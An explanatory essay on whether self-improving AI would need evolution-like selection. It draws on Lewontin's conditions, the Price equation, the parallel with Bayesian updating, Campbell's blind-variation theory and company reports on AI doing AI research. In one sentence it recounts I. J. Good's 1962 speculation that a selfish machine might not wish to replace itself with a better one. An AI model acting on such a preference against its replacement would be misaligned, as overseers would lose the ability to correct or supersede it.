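# Would advanced machine intelligence need evolution-like selection to improve itself?

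## The question and the background it needs

Human intelligence evolved without anyone planning it. Over billions of years, organisms varied, some left more offspring than others, and the offspring inherited much of what had made their parents successful. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, by contrast, are designed by engineers, who then train them, mostly by adjusting the numbers inside them until their errors shrink. Engineers now also hand a growing part of that work to AI systems. Would an AI system that works on improving itself need selection too, making variants of itself, testing them and keeping the ones that do better? Perhaps it could instead work out each improvement in advance, as an engineer calculates the load on a bridge before anyone builds it. Or perhaps selection would act on such systems anyway, because some versions get copied more than others.

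The answer depends largely on what counts as selection. The word covers everything from trying several candidates and keeping the best one to natural selection among things that copy themselves with no outside judge. Evolution can also come before or after design. It produced human designers, and Menezes has suggested that a designed superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) might start an evolutionary process.

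### What there is to improve

Most of the systems at issue run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) divide such a system into two parts in their survey of self-improvement methods, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*. One part is the model with its weights, the numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. The other is the harness, the software around the model: the tools it can call, its instructions and other context, a memory, stored skills, and the code that connects them.

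A model's weights can change while its instructions stay fixed, or the reverse. In SEAL, a method Zhou and colleagues use as an example, a model writes its own training material and updates its weights by training on it. The updated model's performance then serves as the reward for writing better material. In GEPA, another of their examples, only the instructions change. An optimiser reads the records of earlier runs, proposes new instructions, and tests them before keeping any.

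Two further targets lie outside the running system. They are the training method, which includes the choice of data, the objective and the training code, and the research process that produces all of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides that process into six phases, following the research organisation Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. Improving the research process brings the next model sooner without changing the one already in use.

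The main reason for doubting that AI needs anything like evolution is the way engineers arrive at a model's weights. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from random values, runs the model on a batch of text, and measures how far its predictions were from the words that actually came next. A calculation then works backwards through the network to find, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next batch. This procedure, called gradient descent, uses calculus to adjust one set of weights instead of making many randomly altered copies of the model and keeping the best. However, the calculation only shows how to reduce the error through small changes to the current weights,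 not whether a very different set would be much better.

The contrast between evolved brains and designed machines has never been quite clean, because AI development still involves trial and error. After the first stage of training, developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, the attempts are scored, and gradient steps make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is competition among attempts rather than among versions of the model. Gradient descent also doesn't determine which architecture to use or which data to train on, so people decide these largely by trying different options. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes most progress as incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

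### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself in ways that make it better at making further improvements. Better performance at chess or translation may not qualify, because it can leave the system no better at improving AI systems.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, uses a chess engine to distinguish three tasks. The first is consulting an endgame table, a store of results for positions with few pieces left, during play. The second is building such a table. The third is writing a more efficient program for building tables, and only this task reduces the work of improving the engine itself. By Sunehag's criterion, a system shows recursive gain if the successor it helps to build can make the next improvement of similar size with less work than the system needed, or a bigger improvement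 with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue down a line of successors.

Suppose a system needs 100 hours of computing to find a change that cuts its error rate by a tenth. If its successor also needs 100 hours to find the next cut of a tenth, and that cut is no harder to find than the first, the system has improved twice, but not recursively. If the successor needs only 80 hours, and the one after that 65, the improvement is recursive.

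By this standard, much of what is called recursive self-improvement does not qualify, or has not been shown to. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey, likewise argues that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. On the survey's reading, existing studies show systems keeping useful changes and, in limited settings, getting better at producing the next ones, but do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

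Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that no such system exists yet. The difference affects how to read claims about progress, because Anthropic's definition rules out human involvement that the broader one allows. Under the broader definition, people can still choose goals and check results, as long as the system's contribution to its own improvement makes its later contributions better.

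The idea that machines could improve themselves is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

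Good's two premises are not enough to show that designing a better machine would lead to an explosion, because the difficulty of finding each new design might grow faster than the designer's ability. The argument is about what the machine could achieve, and it leaves the method of design open. The machine could breed ten thousand candidates and test them all, or it could derive a blueprint from theory.

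At least a few years earlier, Good imagined machine improvement as closer to schooling than to breeding. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a baby as a complicated device produced by billions of years of evolution. As a shortcut, Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending many times as much to reach that of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Evolution had produced the baby to be imitated, but it had no part in this procedure. Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for instance by growing larger. This is an early example of the choice, discussed later, between altering one continuing system and producing rivals to it.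 Selection appears in the essay as a fallback. Good thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but if it did, the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women.

### Three readings of "need"

The claim that self-improving AI would "need" selection can mean at least three things, and a good argument for one may not support another at all.

*Necessity* is the strongest reading, on which a system cannot keep improving itself without selection. One clear case of sustained self-improvement without selection would refute it, but successful cases with selection cannot prove it, however many there are, because another method might also have worked. A defender of necessity therefore needs a general argument about what knowledge is or how search works.

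*Advantage* is a weaker claim, that other ways to improve exist but use more resources, take longer or get stuck earlier. The size of the advantage can change with the task, the resources each test takes, and how well the system can predict the result of a change before trying it. The claim could also be true of today's systems and false of later ones. The relevant evidence compares methods, ideally two with the same resources and the same starting point.

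*Inevitability* is the different claim that selection will happen whether or not it is useful to anyone. For selection to happen, it may be enough that versions of a system differ, that the differences affect which versions people or machines copy and keep running, and that the copies inherit those differences.

Selection in agriculture can be deliberate or unintended. A plant breeder who crosses strains of wheat and keeps the best rows uses selection because it is useful. Gene editing can now produce some of the same traits, so breeding may be useful for those traits but isn't necessary. Selection also happens when a farmer sprays herbicide and the weeds that survive set seed. The weeds become resistant over time, although nobody wanted or needed them to.

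These readings are easy to confuse. AI developers' current use of selection is some evidence for advantage, since people tend to keep using what works, but almost none for necessity. A proof that some ideal machine could improve itself without a single trial would count against necessity but would not affect the case for inevitability, which depends on what happens among many machines rather than on how one of them reasons.

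### How much of AI research AI now does

AI systems already do a large part of the work of building AI, but it is hard to establish how large. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the empirical evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Most of the figures that follow come from such releases.

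Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and not their quality. In September it added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to show the public that work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading, on the Epoch AI scale behind the index, means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human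 supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, but they were not necessarily a population of variants, since any number of agents can run on identical weights.

OpenAI gave a broadly similar account the same month. By its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

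The nearest thing to an outside check came on November 5, 2026, from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, after eleven weeks of work METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Human researchers remained in control, and AI served mostly as a research assistant. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material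 had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

None of this is recursive self-improvement on Anthropic's strict definition. It may be the beginning of it on the broader definition, but a faster pace is not enough to show that. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more total work, if enough extra machine labour goes in. OpenAI is adding a good deal of machine labour, with three agent-days for every human day.

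How people and AI divided the work is more informative than the totals. In one test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster by repeatedly rewriting and timing it. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People had set the goal and the measure of success beforehand. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale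 models.

The models look weaker at deciding what is worth trying. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked various models for a better next step. Its best model in April 2026 beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, according to another copy of Claude that could see how the session had ended. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

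The machines produce most of the candidates and, within a fixed task, do much of the testing. People still choose the problems and the measures of success, and decide which results to build on. These loops are some evidence that testing candidates against a fixed score helps, which is the advantage reading, although neither company ran the same tasks without trials for comparison. They provide little evidence about whether selection is necessary, because no system has yet had to make those choices by itself.

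## What makes a process evolution-like

The research loops at Anthropic and OpenAI make candidates, score them and keep some. A dog breeder does something similar with puppies, and so does a cook who tries four recipes and writes down the best one. Dogs clearly evolved through breeding, but few people would say the recipes evolved. The conditions biologists use for evolution by natural selection help explain the difference and judge which case a self-improving AI system more closely resembles.

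### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited list of conditions comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too (inheritance). If all three conditions hold, the population will change.

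Lewontin wrote that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve", without specifying a mechanism of inheritance. The entities don't have to compete for resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes the more common one. A program could likewise become common because people copy it often, even if there are enough computers to run every other program. But a population of identical agents, however large, lacks the required variation.

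Philosophers have since found gaps in the list. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, height runs in families, and in the next generation height has no effect on how many offspring anyone has. The population has still become taller, so offspring only need to inherit the trait. Counting offspring can also mislead. If every cell splits in two, but one type splits daily and another every two days, all cells have the same number of offspring. Yet after ten days a cell of the faster type has 1,024 descendants and one of the slower type has 32. Versions of an AI system could likewise differ in how quickly they produce successors.

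Self-redesign casts more doubt on inheritance than on any other condition. An AI system could write its successor from scratch, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects that such descendants may have little in common with their parents after a single generation. Godfrey-Smith's standard is fairly easy to meet, because offspring need only resemble their parents more than randomly chosen members of the two generations resemble each other. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* uses a stricter test from the biologist George Williams, who counts hereditary information as a unit of evolution if selection between competing units outweighs the loss of information in copying. A successor that shares none of its parent's code could still pass both tests if it keeps the parent's successful search method,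 but it would fail if its design draws on nothing that made the parent successful.

Some definitions also require blind variation, meaning that changes arise regardless of whether they will help. *Darwin Machines, Universal Darwinism* (1996), an online notebook, includes this condition and uses it to distinguish Darwin's theory from that of Lamarck, an earlier naturalist associated with the inheritance of useful changes acquired during life. By that standard, a language model that reads a failed program and proposes a repair is not part of an evolutionary process.

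Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be blind. Selection can act on directed variation too, he argues, though it may then explain less of the result. His version is more useful for the question about AI because it makes blindness a matter of degree. Even biological evolution may not be completely blind. Watson (2017), in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, describes computer models in which networks of interacting genes change under selection in the way that neural networks learn, so that past selection shapes which variants turn up later. For instance, if an animal's limbs vary in length together, a taller animal takes one change instead of a separate change for each limb. The mutations are still random, but some effects are more likely than others.

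### Four levels of selection

Suppose a program has to find the right setting of 20 on-off switches, and a scorer reports how many are right. The simplest method, called generate and test, is to make a batch of random settings, score them and take the best. The candidates vary and only one survives, but there is no inheritance, because the next batch is also random. There are 2²⁰ possible settings, so random guessing takes about a million guesses, on average, to find the right one.

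Single-line selection adds inheritance. The program keeps its best setting so far (the incumbent), flips one switch, and keeps the change only if the score goes up. If it goes through the switches in order, it finishes after 20 tests. It needs so few tests because it builds on earlier successes, which is possible only if the score gives credit for partial success. If the score rose only when all 20 switches were right, inheritance wouldn't help, because the program would have nothing to build on.

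Population search keeps many versions at once and chooses parents among them, partly by score. Suppose flipping either of two of the switches alone lowers the score, but flipping both raises it. A single-line search that flips one switch at a time rejects each flip and gets stuck. Population search can keep a version that scores slightly lower, flip the other switch in one of its descendants, and reach a higher score. But it also has to test versions that may never lead to an improvement.

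These three methods all use a score that somebody chose, whereas natural selection has no such score and whatever persists and copies itself becomes common. Natural selection can also happen without living things. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If the ingredients lasted, an hour at those rates would multiply the ordinary RNA about 25,000 times and the mutant about a billion times. The experimenters chose the chemical, but they did not have to examine the molecules or choose which ones to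 keep.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

When a population improves, part of the improvement may come from some members being copied more than others, and part from changes between parents and offspring. An equation by the evolutionary theorist George Price separates the two. Price wanted it to apply well beyond biology, and he called for a single model of chemical, sociological, genetic and every other kind of selection in *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death.

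The equation describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. The change is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is large when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The transmission term is the average difference between parents and their offspring, with more weight on parents that have many offspring. Write w for an individual's fitness, W for the mean fitness of the population, and z for the trait:

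W × Δ(mean z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here Δ stands for change, E for an average over the population, and Cov for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Cov(w, z) is the selection term and E(w × Δz) is the transmission term. Dividing their sum by W gives the change in the average of z.

For example, a population of 1,000 programs might contain 500 of type A, 300 of type B and 200 of type C. On average, a type A program leaves 0.2 exact copies in the next round, a type B program leaves 0.5 and a type C program leaves 0.8.

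| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Whole population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fitness | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.41 (mean) |
| Share × fitness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Share after | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 1 |

Each type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by mean fitness. The population shrinks to 410 programs, but this doesn't affect the shares. Fitnesses of 2, 5 and 8 would have produced the same shares. Type C has gone from the rarest to the most common. With the new shares, mean fitness rises by about 0.134 to about 0.544.

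The Price equation gives the same figure. Let the trait be fitness itself. Since the copies are exact, the transmission term is zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is simply its variance, so

ΔW = Var(w) / W

The variance is 0.0549, which divided by 0.41 is 0.134. Mean fitness therefore rises faster when the types differ more, and stops rising when they no longer differ.

This is a simple version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Price (1972) divides the change in mean fitness into one part due to natural selection and another due to changes in the environment. The theorem covers only the first part, which equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the variance from adding up the separate effects of genes. It therefore doesn't imply that fitness always rises, though people often read it that way.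 Fisher allowed for a deteriorating environment and for crowding in a wider model, and Grafen, in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, adds further terms, including one for new variance from mutation. In the example with three types, nothing mutates and the environment stays the same, so selection accounts for the whole rise.

Without mutation, though, mean fitness soon levels off. After ten rounds, type C makes up about 98.7 percent of the programs and mean fitness is about 0.796. It can never go above 0.8, the fitness of the best type at the start. Selection of this kind uses up the variation it depends on, so any further improvement has to come from new variants.

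New variants enter through the transmission term. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) derives this term for mutation as the average effect of mutations on fitness, again weighted toward fitter parents. In biology the effect is usually negative, because most mutations do harm. If imperfect copying lowered every program's fitness by 0.05 on average, the rise in the first round would be 0.084 instead of 0.134. If a competent designer improved every copy by 0.05, the rise would be 0.184. Iacovacci also notes that when all members of the population have the same fitness, the selection term is zero and any change comes entirely from what happens between parent and offspring. A lone AI system that could calculate and build a better successor would be in this position.

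The split between selection and transmission depends on which variants are counted. Suppose an incumbent scores 60, and the system working on it makes four changed versions that score 55, 58, 61 and 66, then keeps the one that scores 66. If only accepted versions are counted, the parent has one offspring and the gain of 6 comes entirely from transmission, as if the system had designed the improvement directly. If the rejected versions are counted too, the whole gain comes from selection, because the four versions average 60, the same as the incumbent. A company's list of released models includes only accepted versions, so it cannot show how much selection went into making them.

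### The same arithmetic as Bayesian updating

The figures in the table also describe a reasoner who builds nothing. Suppose three bags of marbles are 20, 50 and 80 percent red. The reasoner has one of the bags, doesn't know which, and starts by giving them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reasoner then draws a red marble. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, the reasoner multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood (the probability of drawing red if that bag is the right one) and divides each result by the sum of all three. The revised probabilities are 0.244, 0.366 and 0.390.

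Biologists call the rule behind the table the replicator equation, and it has the same form as Bayes' theorem. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed this independently. Shares of the population correspond to prior probabilities, fitness to likelihood, and the new shares to the revised, or posterior, probabilities. Mean fitness corresponds to the overall probability of the evidence, so 0.41 is the reasoner's probability of drawing red before the first draw. If the first marble is red and goes back in the bag, the probability of drawing red again is 0.544.

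Each new observation acts like a new environment. If the next marble is not red, the likelihoods become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the probabilities move to about 0.428, 0.401 and 0.171. Shalizi therefore describes Bayesian updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". Over many draws, the net effect favours the hypothesis that predicts best.

Researchers disagree about how much to make of this. Campbell (2016) argues in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* that any process that performs Bayesian updates is literally Bayesian inference, so natural selection is inference, and inference is not confined to minds. In that case, the population would be the reasoner. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) likewise attributes the updating to the whole population of organisms, with each share of the population serving as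 an implicit probability.

Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, extend the match between selection and Bayesian inference to groups within groups, such as genes within cells. Selection at several levels at once corresponds to inference over a hierarchy of hypotheses. The joining of separate organisms into a larger one corresponds to a comparison between models of different structure, with average fitness again in the role of the evidence. However, their framework only ranks a new kind of group once it exists, and they leave open how its identity emerges.

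Following the same equation does not make two processes the same, and the replicator equation is very general. Harper notes that it needs no biological assumptions and that Bayesian updating is formally a special case of it, since fitness may depend on the whole mix of types in a way that likelihoods do not. Iacovacci adds that many systems grow in proportion and share a fixed total without inferring anything. If following the equation were enough to count as evolution, any machine that updates its beliefs correctly would be evolving, and self-improving AI would need evolution simply because it would need to learn from evidence.

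The match also leaves out new variants. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the evidence, just as a type with no members has no offspring. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that selection with mutation corresponds to prediction about a hidden state that may change between observations, rather than to a simple Bayesian update. For example, a reasoner who thinks someone may have swapped the bags has to spread some probability back to the bags that looked unlikely. This only moves probability among types already on the list, so neither formula explains how anyone comes to think of a bag, or a program, that was not on it.

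The 1,000 programs also differ physically from the three hypotheses, which are just a few numbers inside one reasoner. The programs take up computing time and have to run before anyone knows how well they do. An AI system could consider three designs for its successor, shift its confidence among them as it read more theory, and build only the one it ended up favouring. Its beliefs would follow the replicator equation exactly, even though it never made variants of itself and selected among them. So the identity doesn't support the claim that such a system would need to do that to improve itself.

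### Hard cases

In best-of-n sampling, a common engineering practice, a language model writes several answers to the same question and a scorer picks one. Godfrey-Smith discusses a biological counterpart, a population in which a disease kills one type at a higher rate than another before any individual has reproduced. He largely accepts that such culling is part of evolution by natural selection but not enough for it. *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022), by contrast, argues that selection does not require heredity. Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "selection", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes. The focused sense covers only the sorting of individuals by their traits, while the capacious sense covers the full cycle, including reproduction and inheritance. Best-of-n sampling is selection only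 in the focused sense, so it belongs at the generate-and-test level. If developers then train the model on the winning answers, the next batch resembles the earlier winners, so the process also includes inheritance.

In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of a web page to randomly chosen users and the current version to the rest. This closely resembles Iacovacci's picture of mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated case. A series of A/B tests is single-line selection if the company keeps whichever page does better and tests the next change against it. The comparison alone is not selection, since the company may learn from it and change nothing.

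A code repository with branches is harder to classify, because the same tool can support very different processes. Branches vary, and each inherits nearly everything from its parent version. But when ten programmers work on ten features and merge all ten, no branch does better than another, so the project improves without selection among them. If the team instead keeps ten rival versions of one feature, scores them, and starts new branches from several of the better ones, it runs a population search. Public code can come close to natural selection, with people's preferences as part of the environment. Strangers copy some projects and ignore others for their own reasons, with no agreed score, and heavily copied projects leave more descendants.

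Dog breeding is population search with the breeder's taste as the score, because dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders choose which dogs have more puppies. Biologists call this artificial selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin thought that nature in effect selects animals much as breeders do. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important difference between artificial and natural selection within biology, since preference and choice also play a large part in many cases that count as natural.

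The distinction between artificial and natural selection matters for engineered systems because it affects how much control people have over what gets selected. A breeder who dislikes the results can start choosing different dogs. A farmer with resistant weeds can change the herbicide, but the weeds that survive will still be the ones that set seed. Both kinds of selection can also happen at once. Natural selection continues in a kennel because illness kills some puppies and an infertile dog leaves none, however much the breeder admires it. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it scored its models carefully but users and other companies decided which ones to copy.

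A gradient step seems to fit none of the four levels. The training program adjusts a single set of weights without checking whether the new weights do better than the old ones, so there are no competing versions and nothing is rejected. Developers often add selection outside the gradient step, for instance by trying several step sizes and keeping the best run.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, nevertheless brings gradient descent and natural selection under one formula. In a varied population, the selection term depends on how much the variants differ and on how steeply fitness rises with the trait, a slope that a statistician could estimate from the variants themselves. As the variants become more alike, the estimated slope approaches the gradient at a single point. Selection in a population of nearly identical variants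 therefore uses much the same directional information as a gradient step. But it has to produce and test variants to get it, and gradient descent does not. (Evolution strategies, which perturb the weights at random and score the results, do use variants.)

Frank's formula also covers Bayesian updating, Newton's method for finding the best point on a curve, and Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent. He describes it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It is useful for comparing methods, but it can't test whether a process is evolving, because any method that learns from errors would probably fit it. The notebook on Darwin machines mocks a similar stretch by Henry Plotkin, whose book counts every adaptation, even a tiger's colouring, as a kind of knowledge. It suggests that the same reasoning could equate adaptations with anything at all.

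Under a definition that broad, self-improving AI would need evolution, but only in the sense that it would have to change in response to how well it performs. Even generate and test is a weak requirement, since an engineer who builds two prototypes and keeps the better one meets it. It is a much stronger claim that such a system would need a population of competing versions, and a stronger one still that it would need natural selection, in which nobody decides how versions are scored. Evidence that trying several candidates helps gives little support to either of these stronger claims, so anyone arguing that AI needs selection has to specify which of these processes they mean.

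## The argument that new knowledge comes only from blind trial and selection

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that human thought works by blind variation and selective retention. People come up with ideas without knowing which ones will work, and keep the ones that do. He held that every other process that produces new knowledge works this way too. (He is not the Campbell who described natural selection as Bayesian inference.)

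### From ignorance to selection

Campbell starts from the premise that a real gain in knowledge goes beyond what anyone already knows. People seeking such a gain can't tell in advance which of their attempts will succeed, since otherwise they would already have the knowledge they are looking for. Their attempts are therefore blind, at least at the edge of what is known. Most blind attempts fail, so progress requires a way to test them and keep the successes. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) quotes Campbell as saying that anyone who made a real gain must have been searching "beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind".

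The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar view of science. In his view, scientists make conjectures, try to refute them, and keep using the ones that survive. He rejected what he called the bucket theory of the mind, on which observations pour in with good theories already contained in them. He thought that "from the amoeba to Einstein", knowledge grows by trial and the elimination of error.

The argument carries over easily to an AI system that works on improving itself. If the system already knows how to become smarter, it only has to make the change. Otherwise, it has to try changes and keep what works. Suppose it is trying to train its successor on half as much data, and has read everything published on the subject without finding a method. Its next attempt might make the successor worse, and it will find out only by testing.

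If this argument is right, selection is necessary for self-improvement, not just useful. But the argument may be persuasive partly because of how its terms are defined. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, is sympathetic to Campbell but worries that the claim could be true by definition, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried. Kronfeldner similarly argues that if being creative means finding what nobody could have foreseen, then creativity excludes foresight, and a God-like designer who never made a mistake would not be creative. An AI system with that kind of foresight would still be extremely good at improving itself, and a definition can't settle whether such a system is possible.

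Cziko finds a bolder claim in Campbell, that blind variation and selective retention are fundamental to all genuine increases in knowledge. One clear case of new knowledge gained in another way would refute it.

### Not knowing the answer and not knowing how to get it

Someone who doesn't know what 4,729 times 8,316 is can use long multiplication to get 39,326,364 without trying out rival answers and rejecting them. People can therefore know a method for finding an answer they don't yet know, but Campbell's argument requires them to lack both the answer and the method. He could reply that multiplication only draws out what the rules of arithmetic already imply, so it never goes beyond existing knowledge. That seems fair, but it limits his claim to improvements that don't follow from what the system already knows. The argument leaves open the hard question of how many improvements do follow.

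Observation can also replace some trials. Cziko describes putting a blank brass key into a lock and using the marks the lock leaves on it to decide where to file. This avoids cutting many keys and throwing away all but one. Cziko calls such processes instructionist, because the environment shapes the result directly, and he thinks that training a neural network by working backwards from its errors is another example. He concedes that Campbell goes too far if Campbell means that every mechanism that produces a good fit must itself work by selection. But he points out that such a network can get stuck on a poor solution and may then have to start again from new random weights.

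Cziko still defends the claim for what he calls emergent knowledge, where parts combine into something whose properties nobody could have predicted from the parts. Some changes to AI systems may be like this. Two changes to a training method might each help alone but do harm together, and a developer might discover this only by running them together. But better theory would presumably let developers predict more of these effects. The need for trials would then be a matter of degree, which is a weaker conclusion than Campbell's.

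### The dispute over sightedness

Many of Campbell's critics object to the word "blind". They point out that people use analogy, deduction and models to propose ideas, and that these proposals do much better than chance. The usual term for this is "sightedness". Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute has lasted half a century because neither side defined its terms.

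Simonton is a psychologist and the theory's most prominent defender. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be. The third, v, is how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. Then

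creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = p × u × v

An idea is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. Some of Simonton's own examples show how the two scores come apart:

| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A half-expected idea that works perfectly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
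| An unusual idea, backed by an informed hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A completely unexpected discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The idea in the second row is as creative as it is sighted, so an idea can be both. Blindness also comes in degrees. When James Watson was working out how the four DNA bases pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right, which gives each a v of about 0.25. Simonton adds that Watson's search could have been much more sighted if he had used Chargaff's rules, which are known regularities in the amounts of the bases.

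Under these definitions, a highly creative idea has to be blind, which Simonton admits can look like a tautology. The result also has limited relevance to AI, because a self-improving system needs useful changes, whether or not they are surprising. The quadratic formula scores 0 for creativity, but a system that could improve itself with an equally reliable method would not need to be creative. Simonton's result would matter for such a system only if it had run out of obvious improvements.

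Kronfeldner's criticism is more damaging because it shows that "blind" has been used in three senses. Variation can be random, with every option equally likely. It can be undirected, which is what biologists mean when they call mutation blind. Some mutations may be more likely than others, but not because they would help the organism. Or it can be unjustified, the word Campbell later preferred, which means only that nobody knows in advance whether the idea is any good.

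People's knowledge often directs their guesses even when it doesn't justify them. Kronfeldner's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry made some hypotheses much more likely to occur to him than others, and he then used the same knowledge to judge them. In evolution, as biologists usually understand it, the process that produces a variant has no such link to what determines whether it spreads. Kekulé still had to check his hypothesis, because it could have been wrong.

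Simonton once argued, following the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that blind variation happens in the unconscious mind, which shuffles ideas until a good combination surfaces. If so, even a scientist who seems to find the answer at once has gone through many failures. This is hard to test, but Kronfeldner describes experiments by Seifert and colleagues that count against it. If the shuffling continued during a break from a problem, one might expect a longer break to make sudden insight more likely, but by itself it did not. Insight became considerably more likely when people had first got stuck and then came across a chance clue. These results don't rule out hidden shuffling, but they remove one of the main reasons to believe in it.

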